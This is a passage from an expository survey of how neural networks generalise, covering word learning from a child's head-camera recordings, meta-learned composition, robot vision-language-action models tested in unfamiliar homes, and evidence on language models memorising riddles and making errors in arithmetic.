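The result in the first column is impressive, because the network came within about five points of CLIP with a tiny fraction of its data. The shuffled version shows that the learning depended on words and objects occurring together. By comparing the network with classifiers trained on fewer labels, Vong and colleagues estimated that one labelled picture was worth at least seven remarks, so the network could learn without a teacher, but more slowly.

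The second column shows how well the network generalised beyond its training data, and it did much worse there. It scored above 50% on 16 of the 64 objects and above chance on 42 more, though some of the words had occurred only three times in its training. CLIP's near-perfect score is a poor measure of this ability, because pictures like these were common in its training data. Chollet would call the smaller network's performance local generalisation.

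Some of the network's mistakes show the limits of learning by association alone. Adults mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand, so the network linked the word to sand. A child could look where the adult was pointing, or move the hand. The network also learned from separate still frames, so it had little chance of learning verbs. It worked from written transcripts with word boundaries already marked, and it went through the recordings many times. The study did not address the links between words and people's beliefs or intentions.

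However, the recordings covered only about 1% of the child's waking hours, and perhaps 1% to 2% of the words he heard. Lake told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise in meaningful ways. That holds for a first vocabulary of mostly concrete nouns, but the experiment doesn't show whether the same network would learn much more from the other 99% of the child's experience.

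The result does not depend on this particular child. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, extended the method to more than 500 hours of automatically transcribed video from three children, and again found that the networks learned to match words with objects. However, *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) found that moments when someone names a thing the child can see are rare in everyday life, compared with the captioned images used to train models such as CLIP. Children therefore learn from a noisier signal than CLIP does, and appear to learn more from it.

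### Vision without words

Lake and Emin Orhan had already studied vision without language. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023), they trained networks on about 200 hours of head-camera video from one child, with no labels or words. One of their training methods shows a network two altered versions of the same frame, such as two different crops, and trains it to represent both with similar numbers. To do this, the network has to ignore the alterations and keep whatever identifies the scene.

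When the researchers tested how useful these descriptions were for recognising things, the best networks reached on average about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. They had also picked up broad categories and some ability to locate objects. Another network learned to fill in hidden parts of a picture, and got the rough outline, colour and texture right but struggled with fine detail. Results for two other children were similar.

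This is evidence against the view that a learner needs built-in knowledge of objects before it can sort what it sees into kinds. It does not address the other part of the head start that Lake and colleagues described in 2016, an understanding of how objects behave and what people want, because a network can tell balls from cups without predicting that either will fall.

*Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2023) found that networks given pictures as well as text learned some aspects of word meaning more efficiently than networks given only text. With reasonably large amounts of data, the text-only networks caught up and sometimes did better. So pictures can replace some text, but not enough to explain a data gap of thousands of times.

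### Practising composition

Lake and Baroni, whose SCAN test had exposed networks' trouble with "jump" in 2017, asked a different question in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Nature, 2023). They kept a standard network and changed what it practised. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, is close to the learning to learn that the DeepMind researchers had recommended in 2017:

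1. A program invents a small language at random, in which some words stand for coloured circles and others for operations such as "repeat three times".
2. The network receives several example phrases with their meanings, followed by a new phrase.
3. It has to produce the meaning of the new phrase, and gradient descent corrects its weights.
4. The program invents another language, in which the words mean something else.

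Memorising meanings doesn't help, because they change every time. The network can do well only by learning to work out meanings from the examples and combine them. After training it on about 100,000 such languages, the researchers froze its weights and gave it the same test as 25 people.

In the test language, "dax" means a red circle, "zup" a yellow one, and "dax fep" three red circles. The examples show "zup" only on its own, as SCAN did with "jump". Anyone who understands "fep" will answer "zup fep" with three yellow circles. People gave the answer that follows from the rules 80.7% of the time. The network did so 82.4% of the time when it sampled answers in proportion to their probability, and 100% of the time when it gave its most probable answer. It also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people, such as translating one word at a time, but Lake and Baroni had included such errors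 in its training.

On SCAN, a version of the method made errors on fewer than 1% of the "jump" commands, almost all of which the networks of 2017 had failed. This disproves the strongest form of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, that a neural network could not behave this way unless someone built symbols and rules into it.

Critics reply that the test was too close to the training. The test language was new, but it came from the same family as the 100,000 used in training, with the same kinds of word and operation. For SCAN, the training tasks reshuffled the meanings of words such as "jump" and "walk", which is exactly the kind of substitution the test requires. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that such systems succeed, if at all, only within a very narrow meta-learning set-up. Lake and Baroni's own results support this, since the network failed completely on SCAN commands that needed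 longer answers than any in training. They acknowledge that the method does not enable the network to generalise in ways it has not practised.

Whether this is a serious objection depends on what one wants to explain. A theory of the mind has to explain why people can combine words in general, whereas the network gained its ability from practice that two researchers designed with the test in mind. But people also practise by hearing and using new combinations of familiar words over years of conversation, so the 25 participants were already experienced. In Chollet's terms, the experiment moved much of the generalisation from the test into the training. The network needed only a handful of examples of each new language, but it had first trained on a great many examples of how such languages work.

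### How much of the gap each cause explains

Better networks and training exercises close roughly one of the four or five orders of magnitude in the data gap that Frank calculated, at least for grammar. In the first BabyLM table, changing the design helped more than training on ten times as much text. The comparison with Llama 2 removes much more of the gap, but only by showing that learning ordinary English grammar never required trillions of words.

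Training networks on speech to children instead of encyclopedia articles, presenting simple sentences before hard ones, and adding pictures have all brought small or inconsistent gains. Two other changes to the data had large effects. Matching words with what a child was looking at let a generic network learn its first nouns from 61 hours of recordings, and practice on thousands of invented languages taught another network to combine words. Children often hear words for what they are looking at, but nobody knows how much of their experience resembles the practice on invented languages.

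The rest of the gap is in abilities the small models barely have: knowing how everyday situations work, inferring grammatical rules that a child's input leaves ambiguous, recognising objects in unfamiliar settings, and learning a new task from a few instructions. Larger models get most of these from far more text than any person reads. The BabyLM results can't show whether people manage with less because of evolution, bodily experience, conversation or a better way of learning, since none of the small networks has yet had all of a child's advantages at once.

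## 2022 to 2026: what robot learning showed

Developers of language models could draw on trillions of words that people had already written. Roboticists had no comparable data, because people do not record the forces and joint angles they use to wash dishes. In 2016, Google's grasping arms took two months to collect 800,000 attempts at a single skill. Laboratories later tried to get around the shortage with vision-language-action models, which are networks first trained on pictures and text from the web and then taught to output robot movements.

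### From a camera image to a motor command

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the aim with a robot that has learned to pick up red pencils and should also pick up blue ones without new demonstrations. A network trained only on the robot's own recordings may have tied the movement to the colour. A network first trained on captioned web pictures already represents red and blue pencils as similar, so the movement has a good chance of carrying over.

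Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, gave this kind of model its name. At Google DeepMind, they took a network that answers questions about pictures and made it control a wheeled robot with one arm:

1. The network turns patches of the camera image and the words of the instruction into lists of numbers, and processes them together.
2. Where it would normally output the words of an answer, it outputs eight whole numbers. One determines whether the robot stops. Three give the distance the gripper should move in each direction, three give its rotation, and the last gives how far it should open.
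3. Each of the last seven numbers has 256 possible values, from 0 to 255. If the sideways range is 5 centimetres either way, one step is about 0.4 millimetres, and 191 means 2.5 centimetres to the right.
4. A simple program turns the numbers into a movement, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats.

The robot data were demonstrations that 13 robots recorded over 17 months in an office kitchen, with each demonstration labelled with an instruction. Gradient descent raises the probability of the numbers that match the demonstrated movement, just as it raises the probability of the next word in a sentence. Because movements have the same format as text, one training batch can mix demonstrations with questions about pictures from the web.

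The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion weights and ran on remote computers, so it chose only one to three movements a second. Later models output a series of small commands at once, often 50, which makes the motion smoother and leaves time to compute the next series.

### Words from the web, movements from the robot

Brohan and colleagues compared RT-2 with RT-1, an earlier model trained on the same robot data but not pretrained on web pictures and text. The table gives success rates for RT-1 and the largest version of RT-2.

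| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks from the training data | 92% | 91% |
| Unseen objects, harder set | 43% | 62% |
| Unseen backgrounds, harder set | 9% | 48% |
| Unseen surroundings, harder set | 14% | 35% |
| Average over all unseen conditions | 32% | 62% |
| New kinds of command | 17% | 60% |

The two models did equally well on familiar tasks, so an ordinary test would not have shown the difference. The new kinds of command, which no robot demonstration had covered, included moving a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, picking up a healthy drink, and moving an apple to the cup of the same colour. RT-2's success rate was only 25% on commands that involved arithmetic, such as moving a banana near the sum of two plus one.

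RT-2 was also more than a thousand times the size of RT-1, which could explain part of the gain. But when Brohan and colleagues trained a five-billion-parameter version from random weights, it performed very badly, so size without pretraining was not enough.

RT-2 learned no new movements from the web data. It could not wipe with a towel, fold one or reliably grasp objects by the handle. In another test, a smaller version that had practised on blocks pushed a pen, which rolled off the table. Web pictures show what a pen is, but they contain no motor commands. RT-2 generalised widely in what it could recognise and understand, but only locally in its hand movements. Chollet's 2017 account did not assess these two kinds of generalisation separately.

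### More robots, then more homes

Other robots might supply the movement data that the web lacks. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) pooled more than a million recorded movement sequences from 22 types of robot, in a project involving 21 institutions. A model trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods that smaller laboratories had developed on their own data. A version of RT-2 trained on the pool did about three times as well as the original on skills that only a different type of robot had demonstrated. As with Google's grasping arms, the robots shared what they learned because one network trained on all their data. However, most of the robots were arms with simple grippers, so the 22 types were less varied than they might sound.

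*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), by Lin and colleagues, examined what kind of data to collect, using more than 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 trials on real robots. Performance in new places grew roughly as a power law with the number of training environments and objects. Beyond a certain number, further demonstrations in the same place added very little. Following this finding, four people spent one afternoon gathering data in many places, and robots trained on that data succeeded about 90% of the time on two tasks, in new environments with new objects.

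Under a power law, each halving of the failure rate requires multiplying the number of environments by the same factor. If failures halve whenever the number of environments quadruples, and ten environments leave a failure rate of 32%, then 40 environments give 16%, 160 give 8%, and a 1% failure rate takes about 10,000. The real exponent depends on the task, but on any such curve a few dozen rooms make a robot useful in rooms it has never seen, and making it dependable there takes many more. This fits Chollet's claim that deep learning requires a dense sample quite well, except that collecting enough data to reach 90% success on a simple task took only an afternoon.

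Long household chores are harder to cover in this way. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a model trained partly on about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled two-armed robots in about 100 homes. These recordings made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from fixed arms in other homes, laboratory robots, and web pictures with captions and questions. Given an instruction such as "clean the bedroom", the model first writes the next step in words, such as "pick up the pillow", then outputs the movements for that step.

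π0.5 was tested in three real homes that were not in its training data. It consistently put dishes in the sink, clothes in the laundry basket and items in drawers, jobs that took about two to five minutes each. It was scored on the share of steps it completed, which is more lenient than requiring the whole job.

The most informative experiment separated the effect of unfamiliar homes from the difficulty of the tasks. The researchers trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the amount of data constant, and tested them in mock homes. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. A control version trained in the test homes did about as well as the 104-location version, so by that point the unfamiliarity of the homes barely affected performance. Without the other sources of data, performance was much worse, even for a version trained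 in the test homes. Leaving out only the web data made no significant difference to the chores, but the robot became worse at picking out kinds of object that appeared in no robot recording.

### Thirty strange homes, and a banana for a brush

Four results from 2026 went further, each in a different direction.

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), from the same company, address the charge of narrowness. In 2017 AlphaGo could not learn chess without losing its ability to play Go. π0.7 is a single network of five billion weights that folds laundry, makes espresso, builds boxes, peels vegetables and takes out the rubbish. It matched or came close to the company's earlier models, each specialised for one of these jobs. The training data included failed attempts, which would normally teach a network to fail. Ai and colleagues labelled each recording with its speed, its quality from 1 to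 5, and any mistakes. At run time, they ask for quality 5 and no mistakes.

π0.7 also moved a skill to a different body. It folded T-shirts with a pair of long, heavy industrial arms for which the training data contained no laundry at all. The arms sat at the sides of the table, so copying the smaller robots' movements would not have worked. The network did as well as expert operators did on their first attempts at controlling the same arms remotely. People could also talk it through using an unfamiliar appliance, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, and then use that coaching to train the part of the system that plans the steps.

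The instruction-following tests used four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to the model. Ai and colleagues admit that with such varied training data they cannot easily measure how new an instruction is, a difficulty that also made Chollet's claims about interpolation hard to test. They therefore wrote deliberately odd instructions, such as asking for the object one would use to eat soup. π0.7 also did better than the earlier models on these.

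The second result is learning from one example, which the company Generalist showed with GEN-1.5, released in August. According to Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, a person performs a task once with a pair of hand-held grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds. The robot then attempts the task with the objects in new positions, without any change to its weights. In another test, researchers taught the robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana flat on the table and swept with it. When given a dustpan, it pushed the blocks on with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. Nobody had taught it to use either object this way. Generalist compares the demonstration to reminding the model of something it could almost do already. On that account, most of the learning happened in pretraining. Buckner made a similar argument about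 people who learn a letter from one drawing.

The toughest published test of robots in unfamiliar places was of Helix 2.5, from the humanoid robot company Figure. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed 56% of trials in 30 homes that were new to them. A version without pretraining on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday activities, completed 9%. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园) gives the breakdown in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Each task had 140 trials, and a trial failed if the robot ran out of time or a person had to step in for safety. The last column is a rough calculation that treats each item as an independent chance to fail.

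| Task | Requirement | Successes | Implied success per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | pillows and cover correctly placed | 94 (67%) | |
| Folding towels | all four folded and in the basket | 87 (62%) | 89% |
| Tidying up | all 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 (40%) | about 94% |

The robot handled individual toys quite well but usually failed to finish the room, because small error rates add up over long jobs.

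Figure called the test "zero-shot", meaning without prior examples, but its engineers had trained the robot on all three chores, adapting the model separately for each. The homes and objects were new. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an AI model and human reviewers checked that the test objects did not appear in the recordings of those chores. The developers had foreseen beds and towels, but not the particular ones in the test. The test is the closest thing so far to a measurement of Chollet's broad generalisation, and the result was a little over half.

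Two competitors drew harsher conclusions. Tony Zhao, co-founder of Sunday Robotics, pointed out that useful work needs reliability as well as generalisation. His own company's robot had folded 778 of 785 garments, though folding one garment is a shorter task than folding four towels. Nikolai Ensslen, another robotics founder, said the figures proved that learning by imitation does not generalise, because a system that generalises would work every time in a new place, a standard that people do not meet either. A better objection is that Figure varied the pretraining but did not compare new homes with familiar ones, a comparison Black and colleagues had made. The 44% failure rate could therefore be due to unfamiliar homes or to difficult chores.

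### A chatbot takes hold of the arm

The fourth result came from GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model not designed mainly for robots, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that a week later an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm and gave it paintbrushes and a reference picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth attempt, it had painted a good likeness.

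Other users gave Astra more ordinary tasks, several of which the Chinese outlet Machine Heart (机器之心) collected in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). Astra uses camera images to choose where the gripper should go, and a conventional program calculates the joint angles. Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. When someone asked it to control a four-legged robot directly, 50 times a second, it was too slow and kept going for only five seconds.

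In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026), of the data company Toloka, reports testing Astra on a two-armed robot. When Astra could see the scene and choose its own movements, it picked out the right object in 90% of trials, at about $5 a trial, against 30% for traditional control software. When it worked from written descriptions and could only choose from an engineer's list of movements, it succeeded in 25% of trials, even on an easier version of the task.

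Astra's weakness was contact with objects. 母 (2026), in *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子*, quotes Xu Huazhe, whose robotics company tested the model. It could pick up a chopstick, turn it and hand it over, but it could not move things with chopsticks, stack boxes or fold clothes. Xu said that Astra generalises well over meaning and space and less well over physics, much as RT-2 had done three years earlier, though Astra started from a far higher level.

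Wang Qian, who runs a robotics company, said that OpenAI had bought a lot of robot data and included some in Astra's training (胡, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra降维打击具身智能？*). If he is right, Astra does not prove, as is sometimes claimed, that general intelligence transfers to robots without robot data. The result would still support pretraining on general data, which Wang himself believes in, but it would be weaker evidence that learning from text and pictures transfers to movement.

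### Changing the lights

Robot-learning models can score well on a benchmark and still generalise poorly. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei and colleagues (2025) altered a widely used set of simulated household tasks on which vision-language-action models scored about 95%. Success fell below 30% after modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position. Rewording the instructions made little difference, because the models largely ignored them. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found that success fell from above 90% to zero when objects, positions, instructions and surroundings changed. Some models kept making the same grasping movement after the target was replaced with something else.

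Like the star-and-moon network of Geirhos and colleagues, these models had learned where things usually were. This worked on the original test because its scenes were nearly the same as those in training.

Real rooms change in several ways at once. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) cites experiments in which a model coped with each change separately but failed when they were combined, and concludes that a high score on familiar tasks cannot establish generalisation to new ones. In November, *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?* (2026) still described systematic testing under realistic changes as limited. It proposed tests for mobile robots that separately vary layout, appearance, meaning, procedure and the available sensors.

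The collapse in simulation and the success of π0.5 in new homes are compatible. Developers had fitted the models tested in simulation to a small set of near-identical scenes, while π0.5's training covered a hundred homes, each with its own lamps and camera angles. This helps anyone who can pay for varied data. But the range of conditions a robot can handle still depends heavily on where its data came from, as the critics said, and a buyer has to find out what that range is. Physical Intelligence does not rely on its models working everywhere as delivered. Customers of the service announced in its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) upload data from their own robots and fine-tune the model for their own application.

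### A hundred thousand years, and the sense of touch

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the size of the shortage of robot data in *Science Robotics* in August 2025. A person would need about 100,000 years to read the text that trains a large language model, or about 12.6 trillion words at 240 words a minute without sleep. Robots had nothing close to this much data, and Goldberg did not expect videos or simulation to fill the gap soon for skilled handling of objects. He proposed using traditional engineering to make robots good enough for paid work and collecting data while they do it, as self-driving taxis and parcel-sorting robots already do.

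The companies have replied by collecting data faster. By April 2026, GEN-1 had trained on more than 500,000 hours (57 years) of physical data. Li reports that it averaged 99% success on several simple tasks, compared with 64% for its predecessor. Figure's *Introducing Index* has a section headed "Generalization is a Data Problem", and says that people had uploaded more than 16 million videos to its app. By September, Index was growing by about 35 minutes of video every second, or 5.7 years a day. At that rate it would take about 48 years to reach Goldberg's number. Figure plans to increase the rate a hundredfold, which would cut the time to about six months.

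The two totals are not directly comparable, since an hour of somebody washing up may teach a robot more or less than an hour of reading teaches a chatbot. Figure's evidence that more data helps comes from four models trained on one, two, four and eight units of Index data, with everything else fixed. The error in predicting the robot's next movement fell with each doubling, and the fourth model's error was close to what the trend across the first three implied. This trend covers only prediction error. For the success rate in homes, only two points have been published, 9% without Index and 56% with it, which is too few to estimate how much data would give 90%.

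Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum company iRobot, doubts that more video would ever be enough to teach robots dexterity. In the essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he points out that the human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. When experimenters numbed a volunteer's fingertips, she needed about four times as long to take a match from a box and light it, although she could still see. Video of human hands does not record touch. Brooks adds that deep learning succeeded with speech and pictures partly because engineers had spent decades learning to capture sound and light in ways that suit human perception, and that no such tradition exists for touch.

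The robot in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* has touch sensors in its fingertips and cameras in its palms, which it used to pick out pills and measure doses with a syringe. This answers half of Brooks's argument, because the robot can measure how hard it is pressing, but the uploaded videos still do not show how hard the people in them pressed.

π0.7 is harder for Brooks to explain. It peels cucumbers and folds shirts using cameras and the positions of its joints, with no touch sensors among its inputs. A joint that lags behind its commanded position does reveal some resistance, so the model is not wholly without a sense of force. The tasks that defeated Astra, such as fitting a puzzle piece, are the kind Brooks had in mind, though Astra also had far less practice at moving than π0.7. Touch may turn out to be necessary for lighting matches and unnecessary for most housework.

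### Frozen after training

Camilleri and Prescott thought forgetting was built into deep learning. Developers of the new models avoid most of it by always mixing earlier training data with the new, the same remedy that solved the two-weight example. Brohan and colleagues found that RT-2 generalised better when they trained it on robot demonstrations mixed with the original web data than on demonstrations alone, and they attribute this to the network keeping its earlier concepts. Black and colleagues kept web data in the last phase of training for the same reason.

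Retraining on old and new data together works for a company that stores all its data and can afford another training run. It does not help a robot that has to learn something while it is working, because the weights of these models stay fixed during use. Showing GEN-1.5 a task changes its behaviour without changing its weights, so nothing is overwritten, but the change lasts only as long as the demonstration stays in the input. π0.7 can use at most six past camera frames, taken one second apart. If its owner mentions once that a cupboard is off limits, somebody has to add that to its instructions for the robot to keep avoiding it.

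Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, regards this as the central fault of current AI. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that the term "continual learning" would once have made no sense, because all learning was continual. He estimates that large language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. The two also defend what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complicated than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge is always an approximation and has to keep changing. Chollet likewise starts from the claim that the world produces situations outside any training range, but he concluded that machines need to build new programs on the spot, while Sutton and Javed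 want them to keep adjusting their weights.

Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. He and colleagues published the algorithm in *Nature* in 2024 as a remedy for a related fault, in which a network loses its ability to learn new tasks. They trained a network on 2,000 tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of ImageNet picture apart. With ordinary training, its accuracy on each new task eventually fell from 89% to 77%, about what a network with no hidden layers achieves, because many of its units had become stuck or duplicated one another.

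Continual backprop keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes and periodically replaces a few of the least useful units with new ones. The new units have random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so at first they don't affect the output. The network trained this way kept learning new tasks well.

But the experiment measured how well the network learned each new task, not whether it could still do the first, so the 2024 result doesn't show that forgetting is solved. Replacing only idle units protects the busy ones from replacement, but gradient descent can still overwrite them. In the two-weight example, both weights are in use, so neither is replaced, and training on task B still ruins performance on task A. The training program could plausibly use the same bookkeeping to identify which weights to leave unchanged, and that may be the cure Sutton has in mind. Oak Lab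 aims to build a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

### Robots that still wait to be told

Developmental roboticists had asked for robots that choose what to practise. Oudeyer's group at Inria has since adopted language models for the part of this that used to need an engineer, which was supplying the space of possible goals. The group calls agents that set their own goals "autotelic". In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023), Colas, Oudeyer and colleagues used a language model in three roles:

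1. After each attempt, it describes in words what the agent has achieved, whether or not the agent was trying to.
2. It proposes new goals, and splits them into smaller ones that the agent can already reach.
3. It judges whether the agent has reached a goal, which replaces a hand-written score.

The agent learned a wide variety of skills in a text-based cooking game without a list of goals from the researchers. It extends the group's earlier robots, which recorded a ball rolling the wrong way as a success at some other goal. It also addresses a problem those robots could not handle, since a distance in metres doesn't measure how close "slice the carrot" is to "make a salad".

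An agent choosing among thousands of goals needs an efficient way to estimate its learning progress. *MAGELLAN* (2025) trained a language-model agent to predict its own chance of success at each goal. The agent can then see where it is improving by comparing its current predictions with older ones. Since goals with similar meanings get similar predictions, progress at one also raises the estimate for the others, so the agent does not have to try them all.

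*Language and Culture Internalization for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (2022), an earlier paper by the same group, argues that most AI systems leave out the social world in which children learn. A child acquires language by taking part in activities with other people, and later uses the same words to direct her own attention, plan and invent goals. On this view, a language model can usefully stand in for a culture as a source of suggestions about what to do, but the agent that uses it still needs its own goals, its own experience and people to learn with.

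The robots of 2026 have some of what these researchers wanted in 2017. π0.7 combines vision, language and movement in one network and learns partly from its own attempts, including the failed ones. But its engineers set the tasks it attempted, and the videos in Index show what people chose to film. A cooking game also leaves out physical difficulties such as slippery carrots. An agent in the game can explore thousands of goals quickly because everything is simulated, while a robot that picked its own goals in a real kitchen could practise only as fast as its arms can move.

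## 2020 to 2025: language models and the first high score on ARC-AGI

Vision-language-action models got much of their breadth from language models, which had posed a problem for Chollet's argument since 2020. His 2017 account fitted the practice of the time, when engineers trained a separate network for each task. Translating French and sorting film reviews into good and bad took two networks and two sets of labelled examples. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next word of ordinary text, yet that one network could do both.

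It could also do in-context learning, which the small BabyLM networks could not. Suppose the prompt, the text a user types in, has three lines: "sea → mer", "bread → pain" and "cheese →". The most likely continuation is "fromage", so a network that predicts text well completes the pattern. Two examples appear to be enough here, although Chollet had said in 2017 that a network needs a dense sample of inputs and answers to learn a task.

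However, GPT-3's training data included a great deal of French. The two examples may have taught it a task, or they may only have identified one of the many tasks it could already do.

### A store of small programs

In the third edition of *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet calls a language model a static database. In his account, the network collects millions of small text-processing programs as it learns to predict text from the whole web, and the weights that hold them are frozen before anyone uses it. A prompt works like an address in this database. The prompt "How do you sort a list in Python? Answer like a pirate" retrieves knowledge about sorting and a program for changing style, and the network applies the program to that knowledge. Replacing "pirate" with "buccaneer" leads to a nearby address and a slightly different answer. Chollet argues that the network can blend stored programs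 that lie close together but can't write a new one.

Chollet says the evidence that in-context learning is retrieval is "overwhelming", but he doesn't cite a study for it. The closest thing to a direct test is Lake and Baroni's 2023 experiment with invented languages, in which the network could not have stored the meanings of the words because they kept changing. Someone who shares Chollet's view could say that the network had stored one program, "work out a small language from examples", and retrieved that. But retrieving a procedure for learning is more than recalling stored answers, so the disagreement is then about how general such procedures are. The one that Lake and Baroni's network learned was fairly narrow, since it failed on longer answers.

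Chollet's other evidence comes from small changes to familiar problems, which should make little difference to anyone who understands them.

### Altered riddles

For some months after its release, OpenAI's ChatGPT answered that 10 kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. The trick question in which both weigh one kilo is common online, and Chollet says the model repeated the memorised answer regardless of the numbers. AI companies then corrected such prompts one at a time. He says that more than 25,000 people work full time reviewing failures and writing better answers, and that a corrected prompt fails again after another small change.

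If he is right, newly altered riddles should still cause models trouble. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested this with 30 pairs of original and altered riddles in *The Riddle Riddle*. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation beyond counting the days. The researchers gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and to 100 people.

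| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About nine in ten of the models' mistakes on the altered riddles came from answering as if the original trick still applied. To check for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely to solve the altered version. This pattern would be expected if the models were retrieving memorised answers, but not if they were simply reading the question.

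The comparison with people is weaker. The researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, so the experiment can't show whether someone who knows the cowboy joke by heart would also answer "the horse". The models also had their extended reasoning switched off, though Gemini 3.1 Pro still usually recognised that the trick had been removed.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found much the same with 25 classic logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. Eleven models were nearly perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the altered versions. Prompts that asked for more structured reasoning helped but did not close the gap. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a set of famous puzzles that volunteers had made trivial. One is based on a puzzle in which people take turns opening and closing 100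 lockers, and the usual answer is 10. Gemini still answered 10 after the change had made the original reasoning irrelevant. But the volunteers were told to check that large models got the new version wrong, and to try another change if they didn't, so the puzzles prove that the failure exists but can't show how common it is.

### Changed names and numbers

Chollet also says that changing the names or numbers in a question can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In his example, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must say how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

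In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has, varying the numbers of brothers and sisters Alice has. GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and nearly always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. Averaged over four such versions, GPT-4o got 65% right and Claude 3 Opus 43%, and most other models got less than 20%. The models had no trouble when asked how many girls the same family had in total, which has the same answer, so they could read the sentence, work out that Alice is a girl, and add one. The accuracy of reasoning models of the time, such as o1-mini, still fluctuated on some versions of the problem. Chollet attributes the fluctuations to how often particular numbers appear online, which is plausible, but the fluctuations alone do not establish it.

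The broader claim has held up less well. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) took 100 school mathematics problems and wrote 50 variants of each. Changing the names had little effect on accuracy, changing the numbers lowered it more, and adding a clause that seemed relevant but wasn't lowered it for every model. Many readers took the drop as proof that the models were matching patterns. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test of changed names and numbers on 20 of the original models, using statistics that account for differences in difficulty between problems. Only eight models performed significantly differently on the variants. The new numbers were also larger on average than the old ones, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

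Five of the eight models also no longer showed a significant effect under any of four other prompt formats. This weakens the claim that these models had merely memorised the original questions. But a weakness that depends on the format of the instructions is close to what Chollet was complaining about. The re-evaluation did not cover the useless clauses, so that result stands.

### Adding long numbers

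Chollet uses addition to explain why this happens. He says that a network trained on hundreds of thousands of sums such as 4357 + 8936 becomes very accurate but never exact, and that language models get only about 70% right without a calculator. He argues that a static chain of continuous transformations is poorly suited to step-by-step rules such as place value and carrying, so the network approximates answers by interpolating between sums it has seen.

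In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), a study from Google, Bie, Dick and colleagues asked leading models of 2025 to add two numbers and give only the answer. Most made a noticeable share of mistakes at 20 digits, and all got much worse as the numbers grew, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that usually wrote a short program to do the sum. However, the mistakes do not look much like interpolation. For Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, between 63% and 92% of them were of two kinds that any schoolteacher would recognise. The model had either shifted one number sideways against the other or slipped on a column that added up to 9 or 10, where it is easy to carry wrongly.

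The carrying slips often behaved like independent errors. If the chance of a slip on each close column is p, a sum with n such columns is correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 2% and n = 15, that is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%. A procedure that is right 98% of the time at each step can therefore produce a score near Chollet's 70%.

Addition is harder than it looks when the answer is written from left to right. The sum 4999 + 5000 is 9999, but 4999 + 5001 is 10000, so the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the question. From right to left, each step needs only two digits and the carry, which gives 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases, and training can cover all of them. The network still has to find the right two digits at each step.

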